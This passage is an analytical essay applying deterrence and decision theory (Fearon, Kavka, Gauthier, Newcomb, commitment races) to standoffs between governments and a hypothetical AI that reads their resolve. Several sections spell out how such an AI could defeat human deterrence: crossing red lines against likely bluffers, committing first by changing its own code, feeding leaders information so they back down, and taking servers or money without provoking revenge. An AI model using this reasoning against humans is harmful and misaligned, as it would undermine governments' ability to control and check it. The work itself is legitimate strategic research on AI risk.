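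Middling accuracy is the most dangerous for everyone. With a loss of 100, an AI that is less than 63% accurate crosses no lines, so no government has to respond. Just above 63%, it misreads 11 of the 30 resolved governments and crosses their lines, and all 11 respond. The number of responses falls towards zero only as accuracy approaches 100%. With a loss of 1,000, responses peak at between one and two.

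Governments would also adapt. If a failed bluff is embarrassing or expensive, some of the seventy would stop bluffing once the AI began to catch them, and a larger share of the remaining threats would be real. Against an AI with 80% accuracy, this could continue until 30 bluffs were left beside the 30 genuine threats. A government that the AI reads as a bluffer would then have exactly a 20% chance of responding, and the AI would no longer gain by defying it. At 95% accuracy about six bluffs could remain, and at 99% only one, so bluffing would become rare while still being possible.

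### What hidden weakness is worth

In these examples the AI either crosses the line or doesn't. In the model in Fearon's 1995 article, a challenger can choose how much to take, which changes who benefits when resolve is visible.

Suppose the AI and a state dispute something worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it. The harm from war is 10 for the AI, so fighting is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to it. The harm is 10 for a firm state and 30 for a weak one, so fighting is worth 40 to the firm state and 20 to the weak one. Fearon measures this harm relative to what is at stake, so a state can be weak because war would hurt it badly or because it doesn't care much about the prize.

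The AI demands a share, and the state accepts or fights. A firm state will accept any demand up to 60, because a demand of 60 leaves it the 40 it could expect from war. A weak state will accept up to 80. Because war destroys value, both sides always prefer some divisions to fighting. With a firm state, these are the divisions that give the AI between 40 and 60.

An AI that knows a state's resolve demands the most that state will accept, so there is no war. An AI that doesn't know must choose between demanding 60, which every state accepts, and demanding 80, which weak states accept but firm states fight. War brings the AI 40. If a share q of states are firm, demanding 80 brings the AI 80(1 − q) + 40q on average, or 80 − 40q. This is more than 60 whenever fewer than half of states are firm.

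| Firm states | What the AI knows | Demand | Chance of war | AI's average | Firm state gets | Weak state gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Only the shares | 80 | 30% | 68 | 40 | 20 |
| 30% | Each state's resolve | 60 or 80 | 0% | 74 | 40 | 20 |
| 70% | Only the shares | 60 | 0% | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 70% | Each state's resolve | 60 or 80 | 0% | 66 | 40 | 20 |

When most states are weak, perfect reading prevents many wars. Without it, the AI risks demanding 80, and three times in ten it meets a firm state and ends up in a war neither side wanted. But the states gain nothing from avoiding these wars. Each would have left the two sides worse off by a combined 20, an average of 6 across all disputes, and the AI's average payoff rises by that full 6.

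When most states are firm, an AI that can't read resolve demands 60 from every state to avoid war, and no war occurs. A weak state keeps 40 by passing for a firm one. If the AI could read resolve perfectly, it would take another 20 from the weak state, leaving it with 20. Imperfect reading can be even worse because it can cause wars. An AI that is right 75% of the time would demand 80 from every state it reads as weak. Some of those states are firm and would fight, so war would break out in 17.5% of disputes.

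Even if the AI can read the state's resolve perfectly, the state may not know how strong the AI is. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to a conflict between humans and AIs of roughly equal power, and argues that the two sides would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win. AI test scores do not translate into odds of victory, the two sides have no earlier war to learn from, and people who regard AIs as tools may assume that humans would win easily.

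Suppose a firm state puts its own chance of winning at 90%. It expects 80 from fighting and will reject any demand above 20, while the AI expects 40 and won't settle for less. The AI may know exactly what the state believes and still be unable to correct that belief, because a weaker AI would also claim to be strong. Goldstein expects both sides to bluff, and thinks that bluffs may have more effect than usual because people are so unsure what AIs can do.

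### Signals that only reveal resolve

In Fearon's model, a state cannot get better terms by announcing that it is firm, because a weak state would make the same announcement. Russia faced a similar problem in July 1914, when Germany was backing Austria-Hungary against Serbia. On the 18th, the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, told the ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister warned that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it had little effect in Berlin because Russia would have had reason to say the same thing if it were bluffing.

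Governments therefore turn to costly signals. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes between tying hands, or arranging to suffer later for backing down, and sinking costs, or spending money that is gone whatever happens. Tying hands changes a government's incentives, so it could matter even to an AI that read those incentives perfectly, whereas sunk costs can only reveal the incentives a government already has.

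Suppose a red line protects something worth 40 to governments that would fight for it and 10 to those that would not. A government that spends an unrecoverable 11 on a deployment shows that it would fight, since a bluffer would lose only 10 by giving way. Spending 5 would leave doubt, and spending 20 would waste 9. Slantchev analyzes a similar game and finds that governments should send one signal of just the right size or none.

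Pure examples are hard to find. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, suggests the nuclear missiles that the United States kept in Western Europe during the Cold War. They were expensive and would not have changed the result of an all-out nuclear war, so their purpose may have been to show that America was committed to defending Europe. Mobilising an army is the usual textbook case, but Slantchev points out that it also improves the chance of winning, and so makes the government more willing to fight.

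The evidence on whether people respond to sunk costs is mixed. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) ran survey experiments on 1,707 American adults, in which an unnamed country threatened war over territory. Some participants read that the country had paid an unrecoverable cost to send the threat. A cost of 10 on a scale of 10 made the threat more believable than a free one, but a cost of 2 did not. In an earlier experiment by Quek, people played a game in which some were randomly made more resolved than others. The resolved players were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents backed down just as often without the signal as with it. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, surveyed members of the Israeli parliament and found that both tying hands and sinking costs affected how they judged resolve.

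In Quek's game, the signal contained real information that the opponents failed to use. An AI that kept track of who sank costs and what they did next could use it, so it might be easier to convince than a person.

If the AI could read resolve perfectly, it would learn nothing from a sunk cost, and a resolved government could save the 11 it would spend on one. If the AI's readings are sometimes wrong, the signal can still matter a good deal. In the earlier example of a hundred governments and a loss of 100, suppose all 30 resolved governments make the costly deployment, along with 7 of the 70 bluffers, because those 7 have misjudged its cost. An AI with 80% accuracy would read, on average, 6 of the resolved governments and 5.6 of those 7 bluffers as bluffing. Slightly more than half of the deploying governments it reads as bluffing would therefore respond, so the AI holds back from them.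 It would defy them only if its accuracy were above 94%, compared with 63% without the signal.

This calculation treats the reading and the deployment as separate pieces of evidence. If the AI had already used the deployment in its reading, it would be counting the deployment twice. If it had the minutes of the meetings where the 7 bluffers approved their deployments, it could tell them apart from the rest, and their spending would not have made their threats more credible.

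### Whether past conduct predicts credibility

A government can also try to show resolve through its record. Fearon's result about announcements assumes a single encounter, but he notes that words can become informative if similar disputes recur often enough for states to build reputations. Governments have fought over places of little value partly because they feared that giving way would invite further challenges.

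Political scientists disagree about whether this fear is justified. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press studied crises before the Second World War and during the Cold War, and found that leaders judged an opponent's threats mainly by its military power and its interests in the dispute. They paid little attention to whether it had kept its word before. Between 1958 and 1961, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines for the Western powers to give way over Berlin and let each one pass, yet American and British officials kept taking his threats seriously. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, however, found in a 2015 statistical study that countries that had backed down in earlier disputes were more likely to face new ones.

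These findings may be compatible. Press studied how leaders reason during a crisis, when they have plenty of information about the opponent's stakes and forces. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied which countries get challenged, and a reputation for weakness could affect that even if leaders rarely discuss it later.

*Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) explains why the historical record is also hard to interpret. A rival that challenges a state over something the state obviously cares about has already taken the danger into account, so it is probably unusually determined. The state's threats during the crisis are therefore more likely to fail, even though they are more credible than most. Fearon uses this to explain a dispute over deterrence cases compiled by Paul Huth and Bruce Russett. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein had argued for excluding many cases in which the threats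 were not very credible. If Fearon is right, excluding them should raise the failure rate among the remaining cases.

An AI that learned from such cases without allowing for this would underestimate credible threats. The most successful threats would be missing from its data, because a threat that deters a rival from challenging a state leaves no crisis to record.

Past conduct is also among the main evidence an AI would use to judge a government's resolve, so a reputation for firmness would give it no new reason to change its estimate. If Press is right, the AI would do better to study what the government stands to lose in the present dispute, which is often easier to find out than what its leaders are thinking. A bluff over something plainly unimportant to the state would then be easy to see through, however firm the state had been in the past.

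An AI that reads a government's resolve accurately could even reduce that resolve. Suppose that by responding to a challenge, a government would lose 30, win back something worth 20, and gain another 15 from looking firm to future challengers. It responds, because 35 is more than 30. Now suppose that the only likely challenger is an AI that reads its resolve afresh in every crisis. Responding today would not make the next threat any more believable, so the government would lose 30 to gain only 20, and it would not respond. The AI can foresee this and cross the line. In practice, human rivals would probably be watching too, so the government would still have some reputational reason to respond.

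### Whether a resolved government gains from being readable

Slantchev writes that resolved governments "would dearly love" to reveal their commitments if they could make others believe them. Whether they benefit when an AI can read their resolve depends on what the AI would have done without that information. If only 10 of the hundred governments would respond, an uninformed AI crosses every line, and all ten have to carry out responses they had hoped to avoid. An AI that read resolve perfectly would not cross those ten governments' lines. If 30 would respond, an uninformed AI already holds back from everyone, so the resolved governments gain nothing from perfect reading. Some of them lose if the reading is accurate enough for the AI to act on but still sometimes wrong.

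In Fearon's model, a firm state never gains. It ends up with 40 in every row of the table because the AI can adjust its demand. If the AI had to take everything or nothing, a state it read as firm would keep everything, but when the AI can take a part, it can use its reading to judge how much it can get away with taking. This result depends on the AI making the final offer. If the state made that offer, it could give the AI 40, keep 60, and have nothing to fear from the AI knowing its resolve.

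Resolved governments that stand to gain from it could try to make themselves easier to read, for instance by publishing their plans for a response. This would hurt bluffers, since the AI could start to treat secrecy as a sign of weakness. But resolved governments also have good reasons for secrecy. In February 1904 Japan's chief of staff gave his country an even chance of beating Russia, provided it attacked at once, while Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. Japan could hardly have corrected them by showing them its plans. As long as resolved governments also keep secrets, an AI cannot infer much from a government's secrecy.

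A government usually has to decide how secretive to be before it knows which of its threats it will mean. Suppose an AI would gain 20 by crossing a red line and lose 100 if the government responded. A government that means 30% of its threats can deter every crossing if the AI cannot read its resolve, but only 30% of them if the AI can. If it means only 10% of its threats, it deters no crossings by being opaque and 10% by being readable. Secrecy is therefore better for a government that means more than one in five of its threats. If the AI would lose 1,000 from a response, that threshold falls to one in fifty, so the governments with the most destructive threats gain the most from staying hard to read.

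## Whether a government can truly intend to retaliate

A government knows as well as the AI does that retaliating after a failed threat may only add to its losses, so it may not be able to sincerely intend to retaliate. Philosophers argued about this during the Cold War, mostly with nuclear weapons in mind.

Suppose a state would lose 50 if it were attacked and another 30 if it retaliated, and would gain nothing by retaliating. If the state does not intend to retaliate, the AI predicts this and attacks, and the state loses 50. If it does intend to, suppose the AI still attacks one time in ten, perhaps by mistake. The state then loses 80 one time in ten, or 8 on average, so it is better off intending to retaliate. But once an attack has come, the state has lost 50 whatever it does next, and it can avoid losing another 30 by not retaliating.

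### Kavka's paradoxes

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, described a nation whose real intention to retaliate would very likely prevent a nuclear attack by its rival. Retaliating after an attack would be wrong, however, because it would kill many millions of innocent people and might add enough fallout to destroy the human race. Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention to do something wrong.

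Kavka also argued that a rational and morally good person could not form this intention. A rational person's intentions follow from their reasons for acting, and this person sees conclusive reasons against retaliating. They could vow to retaliate, but that would only be an attempt to form the intention. To succeed, they would have to come to care more about retribution than about innocent lives, perhaps through some programme of re-education. So it could be right for good people to corrupt themselves. Vengeful people, who want to punish an attacker however much it harms others, could form the intention without changing.

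A government can avoid this problem by bluffing, so Kavka expected it to arise rarely in practice. In Kavka's account, bluffing fails when the defender is a bad liar or a group that has to decide collectively, or when the opponent is shrewd and knows the defender well. Those conditions would be normal against an AI that could tell what leaders and institutions really intended. Kavka also suggested that a government could bluff while it tried to form the real intention, and keep bluffing if it failed. That fallback would not work against an AI that read the government's intentions accurately.

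### The toxin puzzle

In 1983 Kavka published a version of the problem that leaves out the morality. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A mind-reading machine checks whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money is in your account by morning. You keep the money even if you don't drink the toxin. You may not arrange for someone to force you to drink it, or to fine you if you don't.

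Most people would gladly be ill for a day for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. You know this tonight, so you expect not to drink it, and it is hard to see how you could intend to do something you expect not to do. Kavka thought you could not, because people cannot form an intention at will when they see no reason to act on it.

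A government facing an AI is in much the same position as the person offered the billionaire's money. It benefits from intending to retaliate, cannot fool the AI about its intention, and would only lose by acting on it. Its task is harder in one respect, because the billionaire pays for an intention held at midnight, whatever happens afterwards, while the AI's decision depends on what the government will eventually do. A president might sincerely intend to retaliate and then relent on the morning after an attack. An AI that foresaw this would attack, so the intention has to last.

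### Whether a rational plan makes the act rational

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it is rational to form an intention, it is also rational to carry it out. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) reconstructs his argument as follows. People who judge every act by its own consequences cannot credibly threaten to retaliate, so they suffer attacks that other people avoid. They would do better to choose the most useful disposition and then act on it. If they considered the possibility that deterrence would fail when they chose a disposition to retaliate, and the choice was still rational, then retaliating is rational too.

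In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, the philosopher David Lewis (1984) accepts that it may be right to form the intention to retaliate but denies that this makes it right to retaliate. He argues that these are different acts, done at different times, each with its own consequences. He therefore disagrees with Gauthier, who thought it inconsistent to approve of a policy and reject the act it requires, though Lewis finds it sad that the right act might cause the wrong one.

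Another philosopher, Mark Vorobej, objected using Gauthier's own standard, that people should act on the most useful disposition. Before an attack, that is the disposition to retaliate, but afterward it is the disposition not to, so a person who follows the standard should switch. Gauthier could reply that it is better not to be someone who switches, because such people cannot deter anyone. But MacIntosh points out that once the attack has happened, it is better to be someone who switches.

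Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, withdrew much of the earlier argument and proposed a different test. Under this test, when the time comes to act, an agent should carry out its intention if doing so will leave it better off than it would have been had it never committed itself to anything.

This test gives different answers for the toxin puzzle and deterrence. Someone who drinks the toxin has a million dollars and a day's illness, which is better than having neither, so Gauthier thinks it rational to drink. The state in the example above would lose 80 if it retaliated, but only 50 if it had never made a threat. It should therefore not retaliate, and a rational government that knew this could not sincerely threaten to. The answers differ because the toxin drinker already has the money when it is time to drink, while a government has to retaliate only if its threat has failed to deter.

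Gauthier allows an exception for general policies, such as a firm's policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. Suppose a state has a policy of retaliating and faces ten possible attacks that would each cost it 50. The policy prevents nine. The tenth happens, and the state retaliates at a cost of 30. It loses 80 in total but would have lost 500 without the policy, so retaliating passes the test. If retaliating cost 1,000, the state would lose 1,050 and be worse off than with no policy. Gauthier calls a threat to bring disaster on oneself "apocalyptic" and concludes that a rational agent cannot sincerely make one.

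On this view a government could sincerely threaten to cut the power to an AI's data centres, but probably not to set off nuclear warheads above its own country to disable them. Lewis's reply applies even to the milder threat. The state's policy has already prevented nine attacks, and the state keeps that benefit whether or not it retaliates for the tenth. It has a reason to retaliate if backing down would invite more attacks, but that is an ordinary reason about future consequences and doesn't depend on Gauthier's theory.

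Lewis seems to have the stronger argument about what is rational, but deterrence depends more on what leaders would do. Leaders who accepted Gauthier's policy argument would retaliate for the tenth attack, and leaders who accepted Lewis's reply might not. An AI that could tell them apart would attack only the second group. So believing Gauthier could help leaders deter attacks even if Gauthier was wrong.

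MacIntosh makes a related argument that if you would be better off wanting to retaliate, it is rational to start wanting it, and once you do, retaliating gets you what you want. Lewis replies to an argument of this kind that the act would be rational only in a minimal sense, because it would serve one implanted desire at the expense of everything else you care about. Another, practical difficulty is that people can seldom make themselves want something just because wanting it would be useful.

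### Whether the intention is impossible

If Kavka is right about the toxin, a rational government that sees no point in retaliating cannot intend to do it. Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* describes a stronger view, that a rational person cannot aim at senseless revenge. Both views apply only to rational leaders who can see that retaliating would be pointless, and leaders are not always rational.

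Lewis thinks real leaders would hardly ever be able to tell that retaliation was useless. After a large nuclear attack, a president would know that there had been many explosions, but not how much of the country was left or what the enemy would do next. A counterattack might destroy weapons the enemy had not yet fired, stop the war, or achieve nothing, and nobody could be sure which. Leaders can therefore sincerely intend to strike back if it seems right at the time, and Lewis considers that threat frightening enough. He adds that an enemy cannot know exactly what the leaders intend and has to fear worse.

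An AI that read intentions well would not have to fear a worse response than the state intended, but the rest of Lewis's argument would still apply. To predict retaliation, the AI would have to forecast what leaders would believe after an attack. It might know that a counterattack would achieve nothing and still expect frightened, badly informed leaders to order one.

Retaliating against a hostile AI would often serve a purpose even after deterrence had failed. If the AI was still running after its attack, it could attack again, and destroying some of its data centres might prevent that. A government can intend to do this as easily as it can intend anything else. Intending to retaliate is harder when the AI takes something limited, shows no sign of trying to take more, and punishing it would require large sacrifices. An AI that understood this difficulty would look for such cases. It might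 also make sure that leaders knew how much they still had to lose.

### Anger and revenge

Many people would retaliate even if they saw no good reason to. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that anger is useful because it makes people willing to do this. In one of his examples, Smith wants to steal Jones's $200 briefcase. Jones could get it back by going to court, but would lose $300 in earnings for the day. If Jones cares only about money, Smith can safely take the briefcase. But if Smith knows that Jones would be angry enough to go to court anyway, he will leave the briefcase alone, and Jones will never have to go.

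This works only if other people can tell who has such a temper. Frank thought they often can, because emotions show in the face and voice and are hard to fake. Parfit (2001) reports that Gauthier made a similar point about promises: people are too "translucent" to reliably seem trustworthy when they are not. Frank tested the idea with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan. Strangers talked for about half an hour, then chose in private whether to cooperate or cheat one another for money. Of the people others expected to cheat, about 60% did, roughly twice the rate among all players. But the experiment tested honesty, and people who can spot cheats may not be able to tell who would take revenge.

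McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017), in *Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It*, apply this kind of argument to nuclear weapons. Few people doubt that a country might retaliate after a nuclear attack, even if it had nothing to gain. McDermott and colleagues explain this by an evolved desire for revenge. They argue that the threat deters because people expect to enjoy striking back and want it for its own sake. They also note that in some studies most people felt worse after retaliating. This does not weaken the argument much, because people decide to retaliate based on how they expect to feel.

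According to McDermott and colleagues, deterrence needs either a truly vengeful leader or arrangements that make retaliation as automatic as revenge. Relying on a vengeful leader is a problem, they say, because an enemy cannot always identify one beforehand. An AI that read people accurately could, and this would protect a vengeful government in situations where most others would back down, even if its leaders could not give a good reason for retaliating.

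Pretending to be enraged would not help. During the Vietnam War, Richard Nixon told his chief of staff that he wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to end the war, even use nuclear weapons. He called this his "Madman theory", and it does not appear to have worked. Ellsberg advised threateners to appear irrational or to be irrational, and only the second would be an option against an AI that predicts resolve accurately. Voters could choose a vengeful leader, a national version of Kavka's self-corruption. But that leader might also take revenge for an accident or for an attack by someone else.

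Revenge may also be a weaker motive for retaliating against an AI. McDermott and colleagues argue that revenge is satisfied by the target's suffering, unlike ordinary anger, which aims to change an opponent's behaviour and subsides when the opponent acknowledges the wrong. If people don't believe that software can suffer, destroying it might appeal to them less than killing a human enemy.

McDermott and colleagues suggest that states station small groups of advisers in allied countries partly because the advisers' deaths would provoke a vengeful war. An AI that took over servers or money without hurting anyone would give people much less to avenge, so anger would protect a country much less well against this than against a massacre. A perceptive AI could also predict which acts would enrage a particular leader and avoid them.

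### Leaders who think the machine already knows

Leaders might also behave differently if they believed that an AI had predicted their choice. Philosophers have long discussed a puzzle about such predictions, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that contains $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already forecast your choice. It put $1 million in the closed box if it forecast that you would take only that box, and left the closed box empty if it forecast that you would take both.

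The argument for taking both boxes is that the million dollars is either already in the closed box or it isn't, and in either case you get $1,000 more by taking both. The argument for taking only the closed box is that people who do so nearly always find a million dollars, while people who take both nearly always get just $1,000. Philosophers call the first kind of reasoning causal, because it is based only on what your choice can bring about. They call the second evidential, because it treats your choice as evidence of what the predictor did.

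Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran four online studies based on the puzzle, with 1,305 participants. In the studies with real money, Box A held $1 and Box B held $3 or nothing. Some participants read that an AI had predicted their choice and filled Box B accordingly, and others read that a random device had decided what Box B held. The AI made no real predictions. In the third study, people read stories with the same structure. In one, an employer had already decided whether to hire them, based on a forecast of whether they would interview elsewhere. The table shows how many gave up the sure reward.

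| Study | Random device or no prediction | AI prediction | Human expert's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 200 people | 26% | 41% | – |
| Second, no contact with the device or AI | 15.3% | 45% | – |
| Second, after using the device or chatting with the AI | 15.3% | 42% | – |
| Third, 303 people reading stories | 10.6% | 26.7% | 36.6% |

Pooling the first two studies, Naito and Shirado found that an AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. Chatting with the AI beforehand made no difference. People who knew more about AI were more likely to give up the dollar, so ignorance of the technology does not obviously explain the effect.

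Evidential reasoning explains only part of this. If the AI is right with probability a, taking Box B alone is worth 3a dollars on average and taking both is worth 1 + 3(1 − a), so Box B alone is better only if a is above two thirds. Participants in the second study put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, and those who gave up the dollar did not rate it significantly higher than those who kept it. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in whether they tied their actual choice to the one they expected to make. Some participants may also have liked going along with the prediction.

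In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result of each. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty. The share of this group taking only Box B fell over the rounds, which made the AI's predictions more accurate. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but people may have learned that the box was empty. More surprisingly, 30.6% of the group still took only Box B in the last round, after it had been empty in the previous four.

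A leader is in a somewhat similar position before the AI has acted. Suppose that keeping forces ready to retaliate is expensive, and that the AI has already made its forecast. A leader who reasons causally might save the money, because spending it can't change the forecast. One who reasons evidentially might still spend it, taking their own firmness as a sign that the AI predicted it. The experiments suggest that some people do reason evidentially about a machine, even when it isn't a proven predictor.

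The experiments are much weaker evidence about retaliation itself. If the AI has attacked because it expected no response, the leader already knows what it predicted, which is like choosing after seeing that Box B is empty. No participant faced that choice. They also weren't told the current prediction before they chose, so the experiments do not show whether leaders would give in because they had been told that an AI predicted it. The participants were also deciding alone about a dollar. In the stories, a human expert's forecast had a larger effect than an AI's, so a president might be swayed just as much by a forecast from their own intelligence agency.

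## Binding the response in advance

The rules of Kavka's toxin puzzle don't allow you to bind yourself in advance, but governments can. A government that expects to back down can arrange beforehand for the response to happen anyway, or make backing down worse for itself than responding.

Suppose the state loses 50 if the AI attacks and another 30 if it retaliates, but has put up a forfeit worth 40 that it loses if it doesn't retaliate. After an attack, it will lose 80 in total by retaliating and 90 by doing nothing, so it retaliates even if its leaders don't feel vengeful or accept Gauthier's theory of rational plans.

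A sunk cost can only reveal the resolve a government already has, whereas a forfeit of 40 makes even an irresolute government respond. An accurate AI will predict this response, so the commitment deters the AI more reliably as its predictions improve.

But a state that has bound itself loses 80 instead of 50 if the AI attacks anyway. In Fearon's 1997 model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but they run a greater risk of war.

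### Who commits first

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Suppose a state and an AI both want control of a satellite network, and each can insist or give way. The table shows the state's payoff followed by the AI's.

| | AI gives way | AI insists |
|---|---|---|
| State gives way | 0, 0 | −20, 20 |
| State insists | 20, −20 | −100, −100 |

The state should give way if the AI is going to insist, because losing 20 is better than losing 100, and should insist if the AI is going to give way. The same is true for the AI. With no way to commit, each side might insist one time in five. Each would then expect to lose 4 whether it insisted or gave way, and the two would fight in 4% of cases.

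Suppose the state hands the decision to a mechanism that always insists, and the AI sees this before it chooses. The AI gives way and the state gains 20. If the AI had committed itself first, the state would have given way and lost 20. Schelling compared this kind of commitment to a driver throwing the steering wheel out of the car where the other driver can see it.

Each side therefore has a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, points out that the outcome depends on which side learns of the other's commitment while still free to choose, which is not necessarily the side that commits second. If two drivers both throw out their steering wheels without knowing what the other has done, they crash. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that program themselves to punish bullies but end up at war because they define bullying slightly differently. A state that drew a red line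 could end up in the same kind of conflict with an AI that had committed itself to resisting anyone who drew one.

The AI would have some advantages in a race to commit first. It might be able to commit itself by changing its own code, while a government usually needs legislation, hardware or months of negotiation. If the AI could read the government's plans, it could also take the forbidden action before the government's commitment took effect.

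### When the commitment is hard to see

Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, prove that the side that commits first does at least as well as it would if both sides moved at once, provided the target sees the commitment perfectly and the first side can commit to acting at random with chosen probabilities. This result changes if the target sees the commitment imperfectly.

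Suppose a state would respond to an attack only if it had built a device that responds automatically. Building the device lowers the state's payoff by 5. The AI gains 20 by crossing the line if there is no device and loses a net 80 if there is one. The state's payoffs are below.

| | AI holds back | AI crosses |
|---|---|---|
| State has no device | 0 | −50 |
| State has the device | −5 | −85 |

If the AI can see whether the device exists, the state builds it, the AI holds back, and the state loses only 5. But whatever the AI does, the state would be better off not having built the device. This becomes a problem if what the AI sees is, say, only 99% accurate. If the AI were certain that the state had built the device, it would dismiss any contrary evidence as an error and hold back anyway. The state could then avoid losing 5 by not building it. The AI can work this out, so it has no grounds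 for being certain.

If neither side randomises, the only stable outcome is that the state builds nothing and the AI crosses. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) showed that even slight noise eliminates the advantage of moving first in this way. The game of chicken avoids this problem, because a state that expects the AI to give way wants to insist anyway.

In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997), Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. They proved that another equilibrium always exists, in which the players randomise and the outcome is close to that of perfect observation when the noise is small. In the example, if the AI's view is 90% accurate, the state builds the device 69% of the time, and the AI crosses in about 14% of the cases where it sees no device. Neither can then gain by changing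 its behaviour. The state loses 6.1 on average, compared with 5 under perfect observation and 50 without any commitment. At 99% accuracy, it loses 5.1.

An experiment by Huck and Müller (1998), *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, supported van Damme and Hurkens. Students in Berlin played a game with the same structure for money. Leaders chose whether to commit themselves, and followers received a signal about the leader's choice. When the signal was 99% accurate, 19 of 20 leaders were committing themselves by the fifth round. At 90% accuracy, only 7 of 20 did so in the first round, but 14 did by the fifth. Followers mostly trusted the signal, resisting in only 16 of the 212 cases where it indicated that the leader had committed.

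An AI would probably reason more carefully than these students, but this need not lead it to Bagwell's outcome. In Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of how fully rational players choose between equilibria, they choose the one whose outcome is close to that under perfect observation.

Similar trouble can arise when looking takes effort or money, because a target that is sure what it will find has no reason to look. *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) shows that in many standard games, even a small amount of either makes commitment as useless as if the target could not see it. However, Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment when the target can choose how much to spend on a precise view. An AI that could watch governments easily and continually would be an unusually good audience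 for a commitment. It might still see only part of one, knowing, for instance, that a state had installed sensors and missiles but not whether anyone had switched the system on. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, analyses this kind of situation for guards and attackers.

### When better prediction is a disadvantage

An AI can sometimes lose because it predicts well. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a game, devised by Vladimir Slepnev, in which a human and an AI each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human knows that the AI can simulate them perfectly, so they write 9, expecting the AI to foresee this and write 1. The AI does so, and gets $1 while the human gets $9.

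Decision theorists call a related puzzle "agent simulates predictor". *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, a 2017 post by Abram Demski, discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player has more computing power than the predictor. The player can work out exactly what the predictor has done, but a player who does this before choosing will see that the contents of the boxes are fixed and take both. The predictor can foresee this without simulating every step, so it leaves the closed box empty. A simpler player who always took only the closed box would have won a million dollars.

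Demski's remedy is for the player to choose a policy before running the simulation. In Slepnev's game, the AI could resolve to write 5 whatever the human wrote. A human who knew this would write 5 too, since any higher number would earn nothing.

A government that binds itself is in the same position as the human who writes 9. It gains if the AI treats the commitment as a fact and adapts to it, but not if the AI already has a policy of ignoring such commitments. Soares and Fallenstein recommend a policy of this kind against blackmail. In their example, a researcher can release a virus that will cost the researcher and an AI $150 million each unless the AI pays $100 million. The researcher can predict the AI perfectly and will release the virus only if the AI would then pay, so an AI that would refuse never faces the demand.

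Refusing works in this example because the blackmailer can read the AI. A government that could not read the AI would still bind itself, and an AI that kept to its policy of refusing would suffer the response. So the AI has less reason to adopt that policy when humans cannot verify it. If it adopts one anyway, the government's commitment will not deter it.

### Public threats

The easiest way for leaders to bind themselves is to make a threat in public. Fearon argued in 1994 that voters punish leaders who threaten and then back down, which political scientists call an audience cost. Michael Tomz tested the idea in a survey experiment, published in 2007, in which Americans read about a president who stayed out of a foreign war. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher when the president had first threatened to intervene.

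Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard doubted that public threats do much to bind leaders. In a 2011 study of real crises, they found that leaders usually avoid making threats they can't get out of, and that voters care more about whether a policy is wise than whether it matches what the leader said earlier. The 2013 crisis over Syria fits their view. President Obama had called the use of chemical weapons there a red line, and that August the Syrian government killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus. Obama asked Congress to approve air strikes, but polls showed that most Americans opposed them. He then accepted a Russian proposal for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Obama's critics called this weak, but carrying out the threat might have been even less popular.

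These findings are compatible if audience costs exist but are often small. A small one can still change a close decision. If a government would lose 30 by retaliating, an audience cost of 10 won't make it retaliate, but it could make the government cut the power to a data centre at a loss of 8. Public threats are therefore least useful for the most serious responses.

An AI could probably judge the size of an audience cost quite well, because the cost depends on the public's average reaction, which current models predict much better than one person's choices. The AI could also try to reduce that cost. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in a 2012 experiment that voters are more forgiving when a president justifies backing down with new information, and an AI that wanted a leader to back down could supply that information.

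### Tripwires and delegation

Another way to make backing down harder is to station a tripwire force, meaning soldiers placed where an attacker would have to kill them. In 1910 the British general Henry Wilson asked his French colleague Ferdinand Foch for the smallest British force that would be useful to France in a war with Germany. Foch is said to have answered that he wanted a single British soldier, and would make sure he was killed. The Western garrisons in Berlin served a similar purpose during the Cold War, since they were far too small to defend the city.

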